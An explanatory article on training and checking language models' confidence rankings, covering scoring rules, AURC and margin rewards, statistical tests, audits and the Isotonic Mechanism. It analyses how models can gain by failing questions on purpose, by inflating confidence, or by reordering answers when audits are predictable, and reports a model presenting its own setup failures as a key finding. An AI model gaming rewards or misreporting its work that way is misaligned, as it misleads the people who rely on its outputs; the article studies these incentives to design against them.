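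A designer who prefers the logarithmic penalty can shrink it and limit the range of confidence the model can state. When Tan and colleagues multiplied the penalty by about 0.19, the model could gain from failing deliberately only when its answer had less than about a 0.013 probability of being correct, and accuracy on the HotpotQA questions returned to 62.7%, 42.0% and 20.9%. Keeping stated confidence between 1/203 and 202/203 would remove the remaining incentive, because a deliberate failure would then carry a small penalty too. In 1966, Shuford and colleagues suggested a truncated logarithmic score for exams.

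Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to settle the answers before training the confidence. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to put a confidence score after each sentence of a long reply. One version builds pairs of replies with the same sentences but different scores, and trains the model to prefer the reply whose scores match a fact-checker's. Because the sentences are the same, the comparison never favours worse text. One could train a model to order its answers in the same way, by having it answer all the questions first and then rewarding it only for how it ranks those answers. The model would then have no reason to fail deliberately, even if the reward were the AUROC, although the fault that appears when answers depend on one another would remain. The answers themselves also don't improve during this training.

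### What a reward for probabilities does to the order

Training a model to state calibrated probabilities also improves how it ranks its answers. Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The copy rewarded only for right answers had 63.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.50, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adding the Brier penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 62.1%, but raised the AUROC to 0.69 and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68.

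The copy with the Brier penalty also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward affected calibration much more than the analysis did. That copy's calibration error rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, while the other copy's error fell only to 0.34 when they asked it to write one.

This reward did not always produce the best ordering. On mathematics, the model trained with it had an AUROC of 0.67, while a separate model trained to judge answers from the copy rewarded only for correctness reached 0.78. The model trained with this reward also reached 0.78 when it was first trained briefly on uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

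Researchers still build on the reward that combines a point for a right answer with a Brier penalty. In October 2026, *RL-ARC* extended it to models that state their confidence in both their reasoning and their final answer.

### A reward built from AURC

Luo and colleagues reward the order directly. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes 32 replies to each of 48 questions, with a stated confidence in each reply.
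2. The training program ranks all 1,536 replies by confidence, whichever question they answer.
3. It gives each reply a weight that depends on its place. In a list of n replies, the one in place r from the bottom gets 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1).
4. A right reply earns its weight, and a wrong one loses it.
5. The program compares each reply's reward with the average for the same question, and makes the above-average replies more probable.

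With three answers, the weights from bottom to top are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Each weight is three times the amount an error in that position adds to AURC.

The total reward for a batch is a confidence pool in another form. If wᵢ is the weight of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the total is

w₁(2y₁ − 1) + … + wₙ(2yₙ − 1) = 2(w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) − n,

because the weights always add up to n. The expression in brackets is the score in a pool whose places are worth 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3. The total reward is therefore highest when the model gives its likeliest answers and ranks them honestly. For answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, the honest order has an expected total of 1.67. Swapping the upper two lowers it by 0.60, swapping the lower two lowers it by 0.05, and failing the last question on purpose lowers it by 0.37.

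The weights become very uneven in a large batch. With 1,536 replies and no ties, the top reply has a weight of about 7.9, the middle one about 0.69 and the bottom one about 0.0007, so a reply at the bottom gains almost nothing by being right. A designer could correct this, as in any pool, by adding a fixed bonus for every right answer.

### How well the AURC reward works

Luo and colleagues compared their reward with three baselines, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B: no further training, a reward for right answers only, and the reward of Damani and colleagues. The table shows the results after training on HotpotQA. "Familiar" questions come from two versions of that dataset, and "new" questions come from six other datasets.

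| Reward | Questions | AURC | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Accuracy of the most confident half | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Familiar | 0.60 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.57 |
| Right answers only | Familiar | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.56 |
| Right answers, Brier penalty | Familiar | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.05 |
| AURC weights | Familiar | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.24 |
| None | New | 0.44 | 59.1% | 54.9% | 0.40 |
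| Right answers only | New | 0.47 | 52.6% | 53.1% | 0.46 |
| Right answers, Brier penalty | New | 0.46 | 53.5% | 55.3% | 0.23 |
| AURC weights | New | 0.41 | 62.0% | 59.5% | 0.28 |

On familiar questions, the error rate among the most confident tenth of answers fell to 34% with the AURC reward, compared with 46.5% with the Brier penalty. The three trained copies had similar accuracy over all questions, so most of the gain came from ordering the answers better. After training on mathematics, the AURC reward again did best on average, with an AURC of 0.24 on familiar questions against 0.26 for the Brier penalty. But the Brier penalty did better on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with an AURC of 0.33 against 0.36.

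Several of the paper's checks make the advantage look smaller. When the researchers let the models answer with some randomness and averaged five runs, the gap on familiar questions shrank from 0.07 to 0.03. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, the gap was 0.02. For four of the new datasets, a language model judged which answers were right. The AURC reward beat the Brier penalty by 0.04 with a small judge, but by only 0.02 and 0.01 with two larger judges. The direction was the same each time, so the effect is probably real, but it may be modest.

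On familiar questions, a method without confidence training did better than training on AURC. The researchers took the copy rewarded only for right answers and measured its confidence by how many of eight replies agreed. Its AURC was 0.37, compared with 0.44 for the stated confidence of the copy trained on AURC. A separate copy, trained on AURC with agreement instead of stated confidence as its score, was only slightly better at 0.35. A developer who can generate eight replies per question may therefore gain little from training a model to order its answers, since this training mainly makes a single reply more informative.

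The batch also has to be large. With 32 questions per step instead of 48, the AURC on familiar questions stayed at 0.44, but on new questions it rose from 0.41 to 0.47. Nearly all of that rise was in mathematics. Luo and colleagues suspect that smaller batches, which mean more training steps on the same data, made the model forget some of its mathematics. Halving the number of replies to each question did much less harm.

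### When each answer earns its own reward

The proof that honesty is the best strategy in a pool assumes that one contestant collects the points for the whole list. But Luo and colleagues train the model by crediting each reply only for its own reward, not for its effect on the others.

A reply with weight w and probability p of being right has an expected reward of

w(2p − 1).

If p is above 0.5, a larger weight always helps, so ranking the reply higher helps, even above answers that are more likely to be right. If p is below 0.5, ranking it lower helps.

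The three answers in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55. Moving the 0.55 answer from last place to first raises its own expected reward from 0.03 to 0.18. The other two answers each drop a place and together lose 0.90, so the batch's total expected reward falls by 0.75. Training that credits each answer separately still favours the move.

If every reply follows this incentive, confidence above 0.5 will move towards 1 and confidence below 0.5 will move towards 0, so the order will show only which side of 0.5 an answer is on. The same pressure appears in a single training step. When all 32 replies to a question are right, the most confident one gets the highest reward, so the model learns to state more confidence on that question. Luo and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the model learns nothing in that case from a reward for right answers alone. But on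 a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the average pressure is also upwards, and it continues past 0.6.

The calculation also suggests that the reward needs its plus sign because plain AURC penalises wrong answers but ignores right ones. If plain AURC were the reward, an answer's expected reward would be −w(1 − p), so moving it down the ranking would always increase that reward. In a trial on 6,000 training questions, Luo and colleagues found that the signed reward separated right and wrong answers more widely than plain AURC did, on both the training questions and new ones.

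The published results don't show whether confidence piled up as predicted. The copy trained on AURC stated an average confidence of 0.89 on questions that all three trained copies got right, and 0.52 on questions they all got wrong. Either a pile at each end or an even spread could produce these averages. The paper's plots of the confidence distributions don't help much either, because their smoothing width of 0.15 would turn a spike at a single value into a broad hump.

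In the original version of HotpotQA, the model has all the text it needs, so more of its answers should have a confidence above 0.5. The most confident tenth of answers on this version were 56.0% accurate, the most confident quarter 58.4% and the most confident half 59.2%. Differences this small could be chance, but a large tie near the top of the scale would produce the same pattern. On the version with missing texts, the corresponding figures were 76.0%, 68.0% and 55.2%, so the model did order the upper half to some extent, though perhaps only into two broad groups. On medical exam questions, only 3.0% of answers had a confidence of 1, which rules out a large tie at 1 but not at, say, 0.95.

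A designer can remove the incentive by penalizing each answer for the right answers ranked below it. In a pool with evenly spaced points, each answer earns its usual points if it is right and, right or wrong, loses one point for every right answer below it. When an answer with probability a moves up past one with probability b, its expected points rise by a and its expected penalty rises by b, so it gains only if a is larger than b. In the example, the 0.55 answer expects 0.55 points in last place, but only 3 × 0.55 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.15 in first. Being right still adds at least one point to any answer's score, because the penalty depends only on the other answers. These results follow from algebra, and only an experiment could show whether training with such a penalty is stable.

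### Does an order reward have to be proper for probabilities?

Tan and colleagues object that the AURC reward is not a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't necessarily encourage calibrated confidence. This follows from their theorem. If a reply with confidence c has weight w(c), a right answer earns w(c) and a wrong one earns −w(c). For the reward to be proper, the theorem then requires 1/(c − 1) to equal −1/c, which is true only when c is 0.5.

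Luo and colleagues accept that their reward produces worse calibration, because they aimed to improve the ranking. That reasoning is fair for a reviewer who can check a fixed number of answers and so needs only their order.

This argument would be complete if training rewarded each reply for the total score of the batch. But training rewards replies individually, so being honest doesn't always earn the model the most reward, even when it only has to order its answers. The case for this reward therefore rests not on a proof but on experiments, in which it produced better orders on average than the alternatives.

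### Penalties for pairs in the wrong order

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, compare replies in pairs instead. They train models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. For each question, the model writes eight replies, and the training program pairs every right reply with every wrong one. If the right reply has confidence c₁ and the wrong one c₂, the penalty is

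max(0, 0.05 − (c₁ − c₂)).

A right answer at 0.80 confidence and a wrong one at 0.70 carry no penalty. If both are at 0.80, the penalty is 0.05, which is called the margin. If the wrong answer is at 0.90 instead, the penalty is 0.15. The program adds these penalties, with a small weight, to the usual reward for right answers.

This penalty doesn't push confidence to the ends of the scale. Suppose that, of two replies, only the first is right with probability 0.36, and only the second with probability 0.06. If d is the first reply's confidence minus the second's, the expected penalty is

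0.36 × max(0, 0.05 − d) + 0.06 × max(0, 0.05 + d).

The penalty is lowest when d is 0.05, where it equals 0.006. A larger gap only increases the penalty in cases where the second reply is right. Both replies in a pair receive the penalty, so a reply can't gain by ranking higher at the other's expense.

The expected penalty is lowest when the gap between the two stated confidences equals the margin, however far apart the actual probabilities are. If the replies have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being correct and the model states those numbers, the expected penalty is 0.06 × 0.35 = 0.021, the same as for a tie. The penalty therefore rewards the right order but not honest probabilities.

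The penalty raised each of the three models' average accuracy across six sets of questions and several levels of image damage, compared with a reward for right answers alone.

| Model | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it | Calibration error without it | Calibration error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.8% | 55.7% | 0.359 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 54.4% | 0.329 | 0.340 |
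| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6% | 65.6% | 0.330 | 0.340 |

Cui and colleagues think that learning to tell good reasoning from bad also helps the model reason better. At each of the three levels of image damage, both Qwen models improved by exactly 3.0 percentage points in accuracy and exactly 0.010 in calibration error. Such identical gains are surprising for separate tests, so the tests would be worth repeating.

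The researchers measured accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score, but not AUROC or AURC, so their results don't show how much the order improved. The penalty also compares only replies to the same question, so it can teach a model which of its attempts is best. But a reviewer with answers to different questions needs to know which answers are most likely to be wrong. Luo and colleagues' pooled batch addresses that need. One could also apply the margin penalty to such a pool by pairing right and wrong replies to different questions.

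### Combining the two kinds of reward

Adding an order reward to a reward for probabilities can help when a model gives many answers nearly the same confidence. The copy that Luo and colleagues trained with the Brier penalty had this problem. Its average confidence was 0.45 on the questions that all the trained copies got right and 0.39 on the questions that they all got wrong.

The Brier score does little to prevent such bunching. If two answers have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.58 and the model states 0.60 for both, the expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.0004 per answer. In a pool where the two places differ by one point, the same tie lowers the expected score by 0.02. In general, tying two answers whose probabilities differ by δ raises their combined expected Brier penalty by δ²/2 and lowers the expected pool score by δ/2, so the pool gives a relatively stronger incentive to separate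 answers with similar probabilities.

If the order reward is the pool score for the whole batch, honest probabilities remain the best report when the two rewards are added, because they maximise both. A margin penalty shifts the best report slightly. With the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 from the earlier example, and the weight of 0.2 that Cui and colleagues use, the best confidences move to 0.894 and 0.606. The signed AURC reward needs more care, because it can raise every confidence that is already above 0.5.

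Cui and colleagues combined their ranking penalty with a second penalty based on confidence, though not with the Brier score. They showed the model damaged copies of the images and penalised it if its confidence didn't fall. With both penalties, the calibration error was 0.311 for InternVL, 0.294 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.284 for the larger one, each lower than with the ranking penalty alone. The models also remained more accurate than versions rewarded only for right answers. The results depended heavily on the penalties' weights. For the larger Qwen model, raising the weight of the image penalty from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 58.9% and made calibration worse.

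None of these experiments combined an order reward with Damani and colleagues' reward, so the case for doing so is still theoretical. The combination makes most sense when users need both a threshold and a fine order. If they need only an order, the Brier penalty is unnecessary, as long as right answers still earn enough that failing on purpose would lower the model's total reward. Users with enough checked answers can also train for the order alone and fit the probabilities afterwards.

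## Checking whether a model's order can be trusted

A developer with an answer key can score a confidence order directly. Take again the ten answers from the example of isotonic regression, which turned out, from most to least confident,

right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong.

Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answers have 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5 right answers above them, so the right answer ranks higher in 21 pairs and the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. The AURC is 0.272, the average of the error rates among the top one, two, three and so on up to ten answers. Those rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/3, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 1/2.

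The two measures treat mistakes differently.

| Order | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.84 | 0.272 |
| The wrong answer in third place moves to first | 0.76 | 0.422 |
| The right answer in seventh place moves to ninth | 0.76 | 0.299 |

Each move puts two of the 25 pairs in the wrong order, so AUROC falls by the same amount in both cases. AURC rises more than five times as much for the mistake at the top, because a wrong answer ranked first raises the error rate at the strictest cut-offs. AURC therefore suits a user who will accept the most confident answers unchecked. A reviewer who starts with the least confident answers and can check only a fixed number can count the errors caught. Checking the last three answers here catches three errors, while checking three at random would catch 1.5 on average.

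### Correcting AURC for accuracy

Suppose a second model gets eight of the ten answers right and ranks them at random. Its expected error rate is 20% at every cut-off, so its expected AURC is 0.20. That is better than the first model's 0.272, although the second model's order contains no information.

One correction places each AURC between two reference points. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, which is 0.5 for the first model. The best possible order puts all five right answers first and has an AURC of 0.177. The first model has covered

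(0.5 − 0.272) / (0.5 − 0.177) ≈ 0.71

of the distance from random to perfect, while the second model is expected to cover none of it. This rescaled figure is suitable for reports but not for rewards. It divides by a number that depends on the results, as AUROC does.

If two methods rank the same fixed answers, no correction is necessary, because the accuracy is the same for both.

### How much is chance

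Suppose a model gives 200 right and 50 wrong answers, and its order has an AUROC of 0.75. A standard formula for the error of an AUROC of A, with r right and w wrong answers, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (r − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (w − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (rw).

Q₁ is the chance that two right answers both rank above the same wrong one, and Q₂ is the chance that one right answer ranks above two wrong ones. A common approximation sets Q₁ = A/(2 − A) = 0.600 and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) ≈ 0.643. The numerator is then about 11.6, and dividing it by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.034. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, the standard error would be 0.038. Either way, the true AUROC could easily be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.82.

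Pairing 200 right answers with 50 wrong ones gives 10,000 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because they reuse the same answers. The standard error of the AUROC is 0.034, whereas it would be only 0.004 if the pairs were independent. Adding more of the scarcer kind of answer reduces the error most. Raising the number of right answers from 200 to 2,000 lowers it only to 0.028, while raising the number of wrong answers from 50 to 200 lowers it to 0.024. A developer who wants a precise AUROC should therefore add questions that the model often gets wrong.

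When two models answer separate sets of questions of this size, the difference between their AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap of less than 0.10 is weak evidence. Two orders of the same answers are easier to compare. The developer draws 250 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the two AUROCs. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the difference varies by chance. If many questions concern one document, the developer should draw whole documents instead, because one misreading can cause several wrong answers.

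### Mixed subjects

A model can get a high AUROC solely by stating higher confidence in subjects where it is more accurate. For example, it might answer 100 history questions with 90% accuracy and 100 chemistry questions with 30% accuracy, stating the same high confidence for every history answer and the same low confidence for every chemistry answer.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit |
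|---|---|---|---|
| History | Chemistry | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 6,300 |
| History | History | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Chemistry | History | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600 ≈ 0.81, but within each subject it is 0.5. The order still helps someone reviewing answers from both subjects, because it correctly puts the chemistry answers first for review, but it doesn't help a chemist reviewing only chemistry answers.

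If the model ordered the answers within each subject perfectly but placed every chemistry answer above every history answer, its AUROC would be 1 within each subject but only 0.34 when the subjects were pooled. A test should therefore report both figures, with the pooled one calculated from the mix of questions that users will actually ask. A useful baseline is to rank answers by subject label alone. If the model's order is no better than that, there is little reason to ask the model for a ranking.

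### Ties and rank-calibration

The AURC formula that Luo and colleagues use assumes that no two answers have the same confidence. When answers tie, the AURC depends on how the software orders them. If a model states 0.9 for ten answers and five are right, the AURC is 0.18 when the right answers happen to come first in the file and 0.82 when they come last. The fair value is 0.5, the average over all ways of breaking the tie. To compute it, the developer replaces each tied answer's result with the error rate of its tied group.

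AUROC gives half a point for a tie, the same as breaking it at random would score on average. So if a model first states numbers with many ties and then ranks the same answers without ties, any gain in AUROC beyond chance reflects information that was missing from the numbers.

AUROC can also hide a fault at one point in the list. Suppose a developer divides 500 ranked answers into five bands of 100, with accuracies of 80%, 90%, 70%, 50% and 35% from top to bottom. The AUROC, with answers in the same band counted as tied, is 0.73. Swapping the top two bands would raise it only to 0.75, but a user who accepts the first 100 answers unchecked would then accept 10 errors instead of 20.

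An order is rank-calibrated if more confident answers are always at least as likely to be right as less confident ones. We can measure how far an order departs from this by comparing each band's rank by confidence with its rank by accuracy. Here the top two of the five bands are swapped, so each is off by one place, or 0.2 of the list, and the other three are in the right place. The average displacement is (0.2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.08.

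Chance also produces such reversals. The gap of 10 percentage points between the top bands has a standard error of 5 points, so it is suspicious but not conclusive. Rank-calibration also can't replace AUROC, because a model that ranks all its answers equally is rank-calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer.

### Comparing ways of asking

A developer may have three orders of the same answers, one each from pairwise choices, a full list and stated probabilities. The simplest way to compare two of them is to calculate the share of answer pairs they put in the same order. High agreement shows that the model is consistent, but its order may still be wrong.

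With an answer key, the pairs on which the methods disagree are more informative. Suppose pairwise choices and stated probabilities each have an AUROC of 0.75, without ties, and agree on 90% of the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. Then both methods are correct on 70% of these pairs and both are wrong on 20%, while each is correct on half of the remaining 10%. Choosing the correct method every time they disagree would raise the AUROC only to 0.80. If the methods agreed on just 70% of the pairs, both would be wrong on only 10%, and the maximum would be 0.90. Averaging two orders is therefore worth trying when they are about equally good and often disagree.

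The developer should run each method twice before reading much into a disagreement between them. If two runs of the full list put only 80% of pairs in the same order, the list is unlikely to agree much better with anything else.

### What a calibration test adds

If a model states probabilities, a developer can also test their calibration to find out whether a user can apply a threshold. Passing this test doesn't make the probabilities useful for ranking. A model that always states its average accuracy passes, but it gives every answer the same probability.

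The test can also miss large errors when subjects are mixed. If the model in the example above states 0.6 for all 200 answers, it is perfectly calibrated overall, because 120 of them are right. But its stated confidence is 30 points too low in history and 30 points too high in chemistry. Calibration, like AUROC, therefore needs to be checked within each subject.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend using three graphs together. A reliability curve compares stated probabilities with how often the answers are right, a ROC curve shows how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, and a Murphy curve shows a user's average loss at each possible threshold for trusting an answer. At a threshold θ, the loss is 2θ for trusting a wrong answer and 2(1 − θ) for rejecting a right one. The factor of 2 makes the area under the Murphy curve equal to the Brier score.

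For the four answers from the start, the model gave Canberra 0.95, both canal dates 0.90 and Niger 0.60, and only the Erie Canal date was wrong. A user with a threshold of 0.7 trusts the Erie date, for a loss of 1.4, and rejects the correct Niger answer, for a loss of 0.6, so the average loss over the four answers is 0.5. A user with a threshold of 0.5 makes only the Erie mistake, for an average loss of 0.25. The area under the curve is 0.246, which equals the Brier score found earlier.

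If one model's Murphy curve lies below another's everywhere, the first model is better for users with any threshold. In the solar-flare comparison that Dimitriadis and colleagues describe, the forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had a lower curve than the Korean agency's at every threshold. When the curves cross, the better model depends on the threshold, and a single average score does not show this.

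### Auditing part of the list

If checking every answer is impractical, a developer can check a random sample and award the usual pool points for the right answers in it.

Suppose each answer has the same chance a of an audit, whatever its place in the order and whether or not it is right. If the answer in place i carries wᵢ points and has probability pᵢ of being right, the expected score is

aw₁p₁ + aw₂p₂ + … + awₙpₙ,

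which is a times the expected score of the full pool. Multiplying every term by the same number can't change which order is best, so honesty still pays most, and so does giving the likeliest answer to every question. Dividing the audited score by a estimates what a full check would have given.

The argument fails if the model can predict which answers the developer will check. Suppose the three answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, and auditors check the first 20% of the time because of its subject, but check the other two 80% of the time. Multiplying each probability by the chance of an audit gives 0.18, 0.48 and 0.44. The honest order has an expected score of 1.94, but moving the 0.9 answer to last place raises it to 2.50.

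This can easily happen by accident. Reviewers check the bottom of a list because most of the errors are there. If only the answers they check count towards the score, a pool with positions worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points becomes one with positions worth 0, 0, 2 and 1. A model whose confidence in its four answers is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 then does best to put the 0.9 answer third and the 0.8 answer last, for an expected score of 2.6 instead of the 2.0 it would get by ranking them in order of confidence. The same problem appears in training when the developer has answer keys only for some kinds of question and the model can recognise those kinds.

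The designer can still check some places more often than others. Dividing the points for each checked answer by its chance of being checked corrects for the difference. For example, the designer could check everything in the bottom half and a random tenth of the top half, and multiply the points for the top half by ten. The honest order is then best again, though the few top answers that are checked will have a large effect on the score. The designer should also draw the random sample after the model has submitted its order.

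A single small audit can't show whether a model's order is good or mediocre. With 40 right and 10 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.08. Audits of this size can still keep a reward reliable over thousands of rounds of training.

### When there is only a noisy grader

Essays, research plans and many other outputs have no answer key, so a grader, human or machine, can only mark them roughly. A confidence pool can tolerate some of this noise. For example, if the grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being right passes with probability 0.2 + 0.7p. Ranking answers by their chance of passing therefore gives the same order as ranking them by p, so the pool still rewards the honest order.

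The order can also improve the marks. Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, studies an owner who knows how good several items are and an appraiser who has only noisy grades for them. His Isotonic Mechanism has three steps:

1. The owner ranks the items from best to worst before seeing any grades.
2. The grader marks them.
3. The appraiser uses isotonic regression to find the grades that fit the owner's ranking and are closest to the grader's.

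Suppose the grades are 6, 8 and 5, and the owner has ranked the items first, second and third. The first two grades contradict the ranking, so the appraiser replaces both with their average, which makes the adjusted grades 7, 7 and 5.

Whether the owner should rank honestly depends on how the adjusted grades determine the payoff. Suppose the grader is exactly right, so the second item is the best.

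| Reported order | Adjusted grades | Sum | Sum of squares | Grades of 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, first, third (honest) | 6, 8, 5 | 19 | 125 | 1 |
| First, second, third | 7, 7, 5 | 19 | 123 | 2 |
| Third, first, second | 6.33, 6.33, 6.33 | 19 | 120.3 | 0 |

Averaging never changes the sum, so an owner who cares only about the total has no reason to rank honestly or dishonestly. A false order forces more averaging, which lowers the sum of squares, so an owner rewarded by that sum does best by ranking honestly. The same holds for any convex payoff, meaning one in which each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. With a pass mark of 6.5, however, the owner can gain by lying, because averaging a weak item with a strong one can raise the weak item's score to the pass mark.

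Su's truthfulness theorem needs three assumptions. The owner must know the true order. The grader's errors must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two items' errors would not change their joint probability. The owner's payoff must be the sum of the adjusted grades after the same convex, non-decreasing function is applied to each. Under these conditions, the honest ranking gives the highest expected payoff, and if the function is strictly convex and no two items are equally good, every other ranking gives a lower one. The theorem still holds if the grader is too harsh or too lenient, as long as this affects every item equally.

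Su also proves that an owner will be honest under every convex payoff only if the appraiser's question can be answered by comparing the items with each other. The appraiser could ask which item is best, for example, but not whether an item deserves at least 7. A full ranking is therefore the most detailed report that this method can draw out honestly. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee honesty, though. Asking whether one particular ranking is correct involves only comparisons, but Su gives a case in which an owner does better to answer "no" when the truth is "yes".

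An owner who can't rank similar items can report a coarser order, such as the best tenth, the next tenth and so on, and honesty is still the best strategy. The theorem also holds if the payoff for an item depends on its true quality, as long as better items gain more from each extra point.

An honest ranking makes the adjusted grades at least as accurate as the raw ones on average. The gain is largest when there are many items, noisy grades and small differences in quality. If the gap between the best and worst items stays fixed and the noise follows a bell curve, the raw grades' total squared error grows in proportion to the number of items, while the adjusted grades' worst-case error grows only with the cube root of that number. With eight times as many items, the ratio of adjusted to raw error therefore falls to about a quarter of what it was. If the items are so far apart in quality that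 the grader nearly always orders them correctly, the ranking doesn't improve accuracy.

### When authors ranked their own papers

Scientific conferences are a natural place to try this, since many authors submit several papers and reviewers often disagree about them. For *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed authors at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which received 6,538 papers from 18,535 authors in 2023. Just after the submission deadline, they asked everyone with more than one submission to rank their own papers by quality, and told them that the rankings would not affect any decision. About 30% of all authors completed the survey. They provided 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers, and the longest ranking listed 17 papers.

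The true quality of a paper is unknown, so the researchers picked one of its review scores at random and used the average of the others as a stand-in for quality. They adjusted the chosen score using the authors' rankings, then measured its squared distance from that average. When several authors had ranked the same paper, the researchers tried three ways of combining the rankings.

| Method | Mean squared error | Reduction |
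|---|---|---|
| One raw review score | 2.57 | |
| Average the adjusted scores from each author's ranking | 1.97 | 23.5% |
| Use the author with the longest ranking first | 2.02 | 21.3% |
| Adjust within groups of papers that share the same authors | 2.07 | 19.4% |

The measured error includes noise in the other reviewers' scores, which no method could remove, so the reduction in the rest of the error was probably larger. The first method did best but does not in general make honesty the authors' best strategy, whereas the other two do under certain conditions. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) also reports consistent improvements on the same conference's data.

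Some of the improvement may have little to do with what authors know. If two papers are equally good, any ranking of them, even a random one, contradicts the review scores half the time. Averaging the scores in those cases cuts the expected squared error by a quarter. When the papers differ in quality, a random ranking helps less and can increase the error. The main results compare the adjusted scores only with raw ones, so a test with shuffled rankings would help show how much the authors' knowledge contributed.

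Other figures suggest that authors knew something about how their papers would compare, but not much. Before authors replied to reviewers, their top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 on a ten-point scale and their bottom-ranked papers averaged 4.50. The conference accepted 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones. For 42% of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as well as the top-ranked one, partly because of noise in the reviews. On average, authors had put the probability of this at 37%, so they were only slightly overconfident about their order.

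The experiment couldn't test the theorem about honesty, because nothing depended on the rankings. Only 59% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions. Su and colleagues note that professors might overrank a student's paper to help the student find a job, and that authors might favour papers on which they are first author. They therefore recommend low-risk uses, such as finding papers that need another reviewer. In a follow-up survey, authors named the paper whose reviews had surprised them most. The largest gap between raw and adjusted scores identified that paper 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the largest disagreement among reviewers. This test is partly circular, since the adjusted scores contain the authors' own opinions, but the idea carries over to language models, where a large gap between a grader's mark and a model's order is a reason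 for a person to look at the answer.

### When the model is the owner

A language model that ranks its own answers may break every assumption behind the Isotonic Mechanism.

A model often doesn't know the true order of its answers. An AUROC of 0.75 means that when one right answer is paired with one wrong answer, the model misorders a quarter of the pairs. Su shows that an owner who must choose between two wrong rankings does at least as well with the better one, if correcting misplaced pairs in the worse ranking can turn it into the better one. But this result compares rankings with a fixed true order and doesn't settle what a model should report when it has only probabilities.

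Models also fail to detect some of their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests in which the research group Epoch AI gave models its regular work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In one test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the text limit so low for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. If it had ranked its findings by confidence, it might well have put that one near the top.

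The grader's errors may also follow different patterns for different answers. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the marks vary less for an answer with a 0.9 probability of being marked right than for one with a 0.5 probability. The 2023 extension of the mechanism to the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes right-or-wrong marks, deals with this. The problem is harder when the grader is a similar model with the same misconceptions. The model and the grader then favor the same wrong answer, so the mechanism doesn't adjust the marks. If the model can predict what the grader likes, it does best to rank its answers by the marks it expects, whether or not the answers are correct.

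The designer chooses the reward, but a careless choice breaks the convexity assumption. A reward equal to the sum of the adjusted grades gives no incentive to rank honestly, and one based on a pass mark can favor a false order. But a strictly convex reward is higher on average for an uncertain grade than for a certain one with the same mean, so a model may learn to write answers that graders find hard to judge.

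Models may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

The harm from self-preference depends on what is in the list. If a model overrates all its own answers by the same amount, a list of only those answers stays in the correct order. The order can go wrong when the list also includes human answers. A model that adds 0.15 to its own answers will rank one with a 0.70 probability of being right above a human answer with 0.80. A model can also put its own answers in the wrong order if it favours those that sound most like its usual writing. If two answers have true probabilities of 0.62 and 0.55, adding 0.05 to the first and 0.15 to the second reverses their order.

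A developer can test whether a model favours its own answers by asking it to rank them together with human answers to other questions, all already checked for correctness. Suppose the model ranks the right answer higher in 85% of pairs where its own answer is right and the human's is wrong, but in only 60% of pairs where the human's is right and its own is wrong. A gap that large suggests that the model favours its own work, though the human answers may also have come from questions it finds harder to judge. To separate the two explanations, the developer can have another model reword all the answers in one style, remove any sign of who wrote them, and see whether the gap shrinks.
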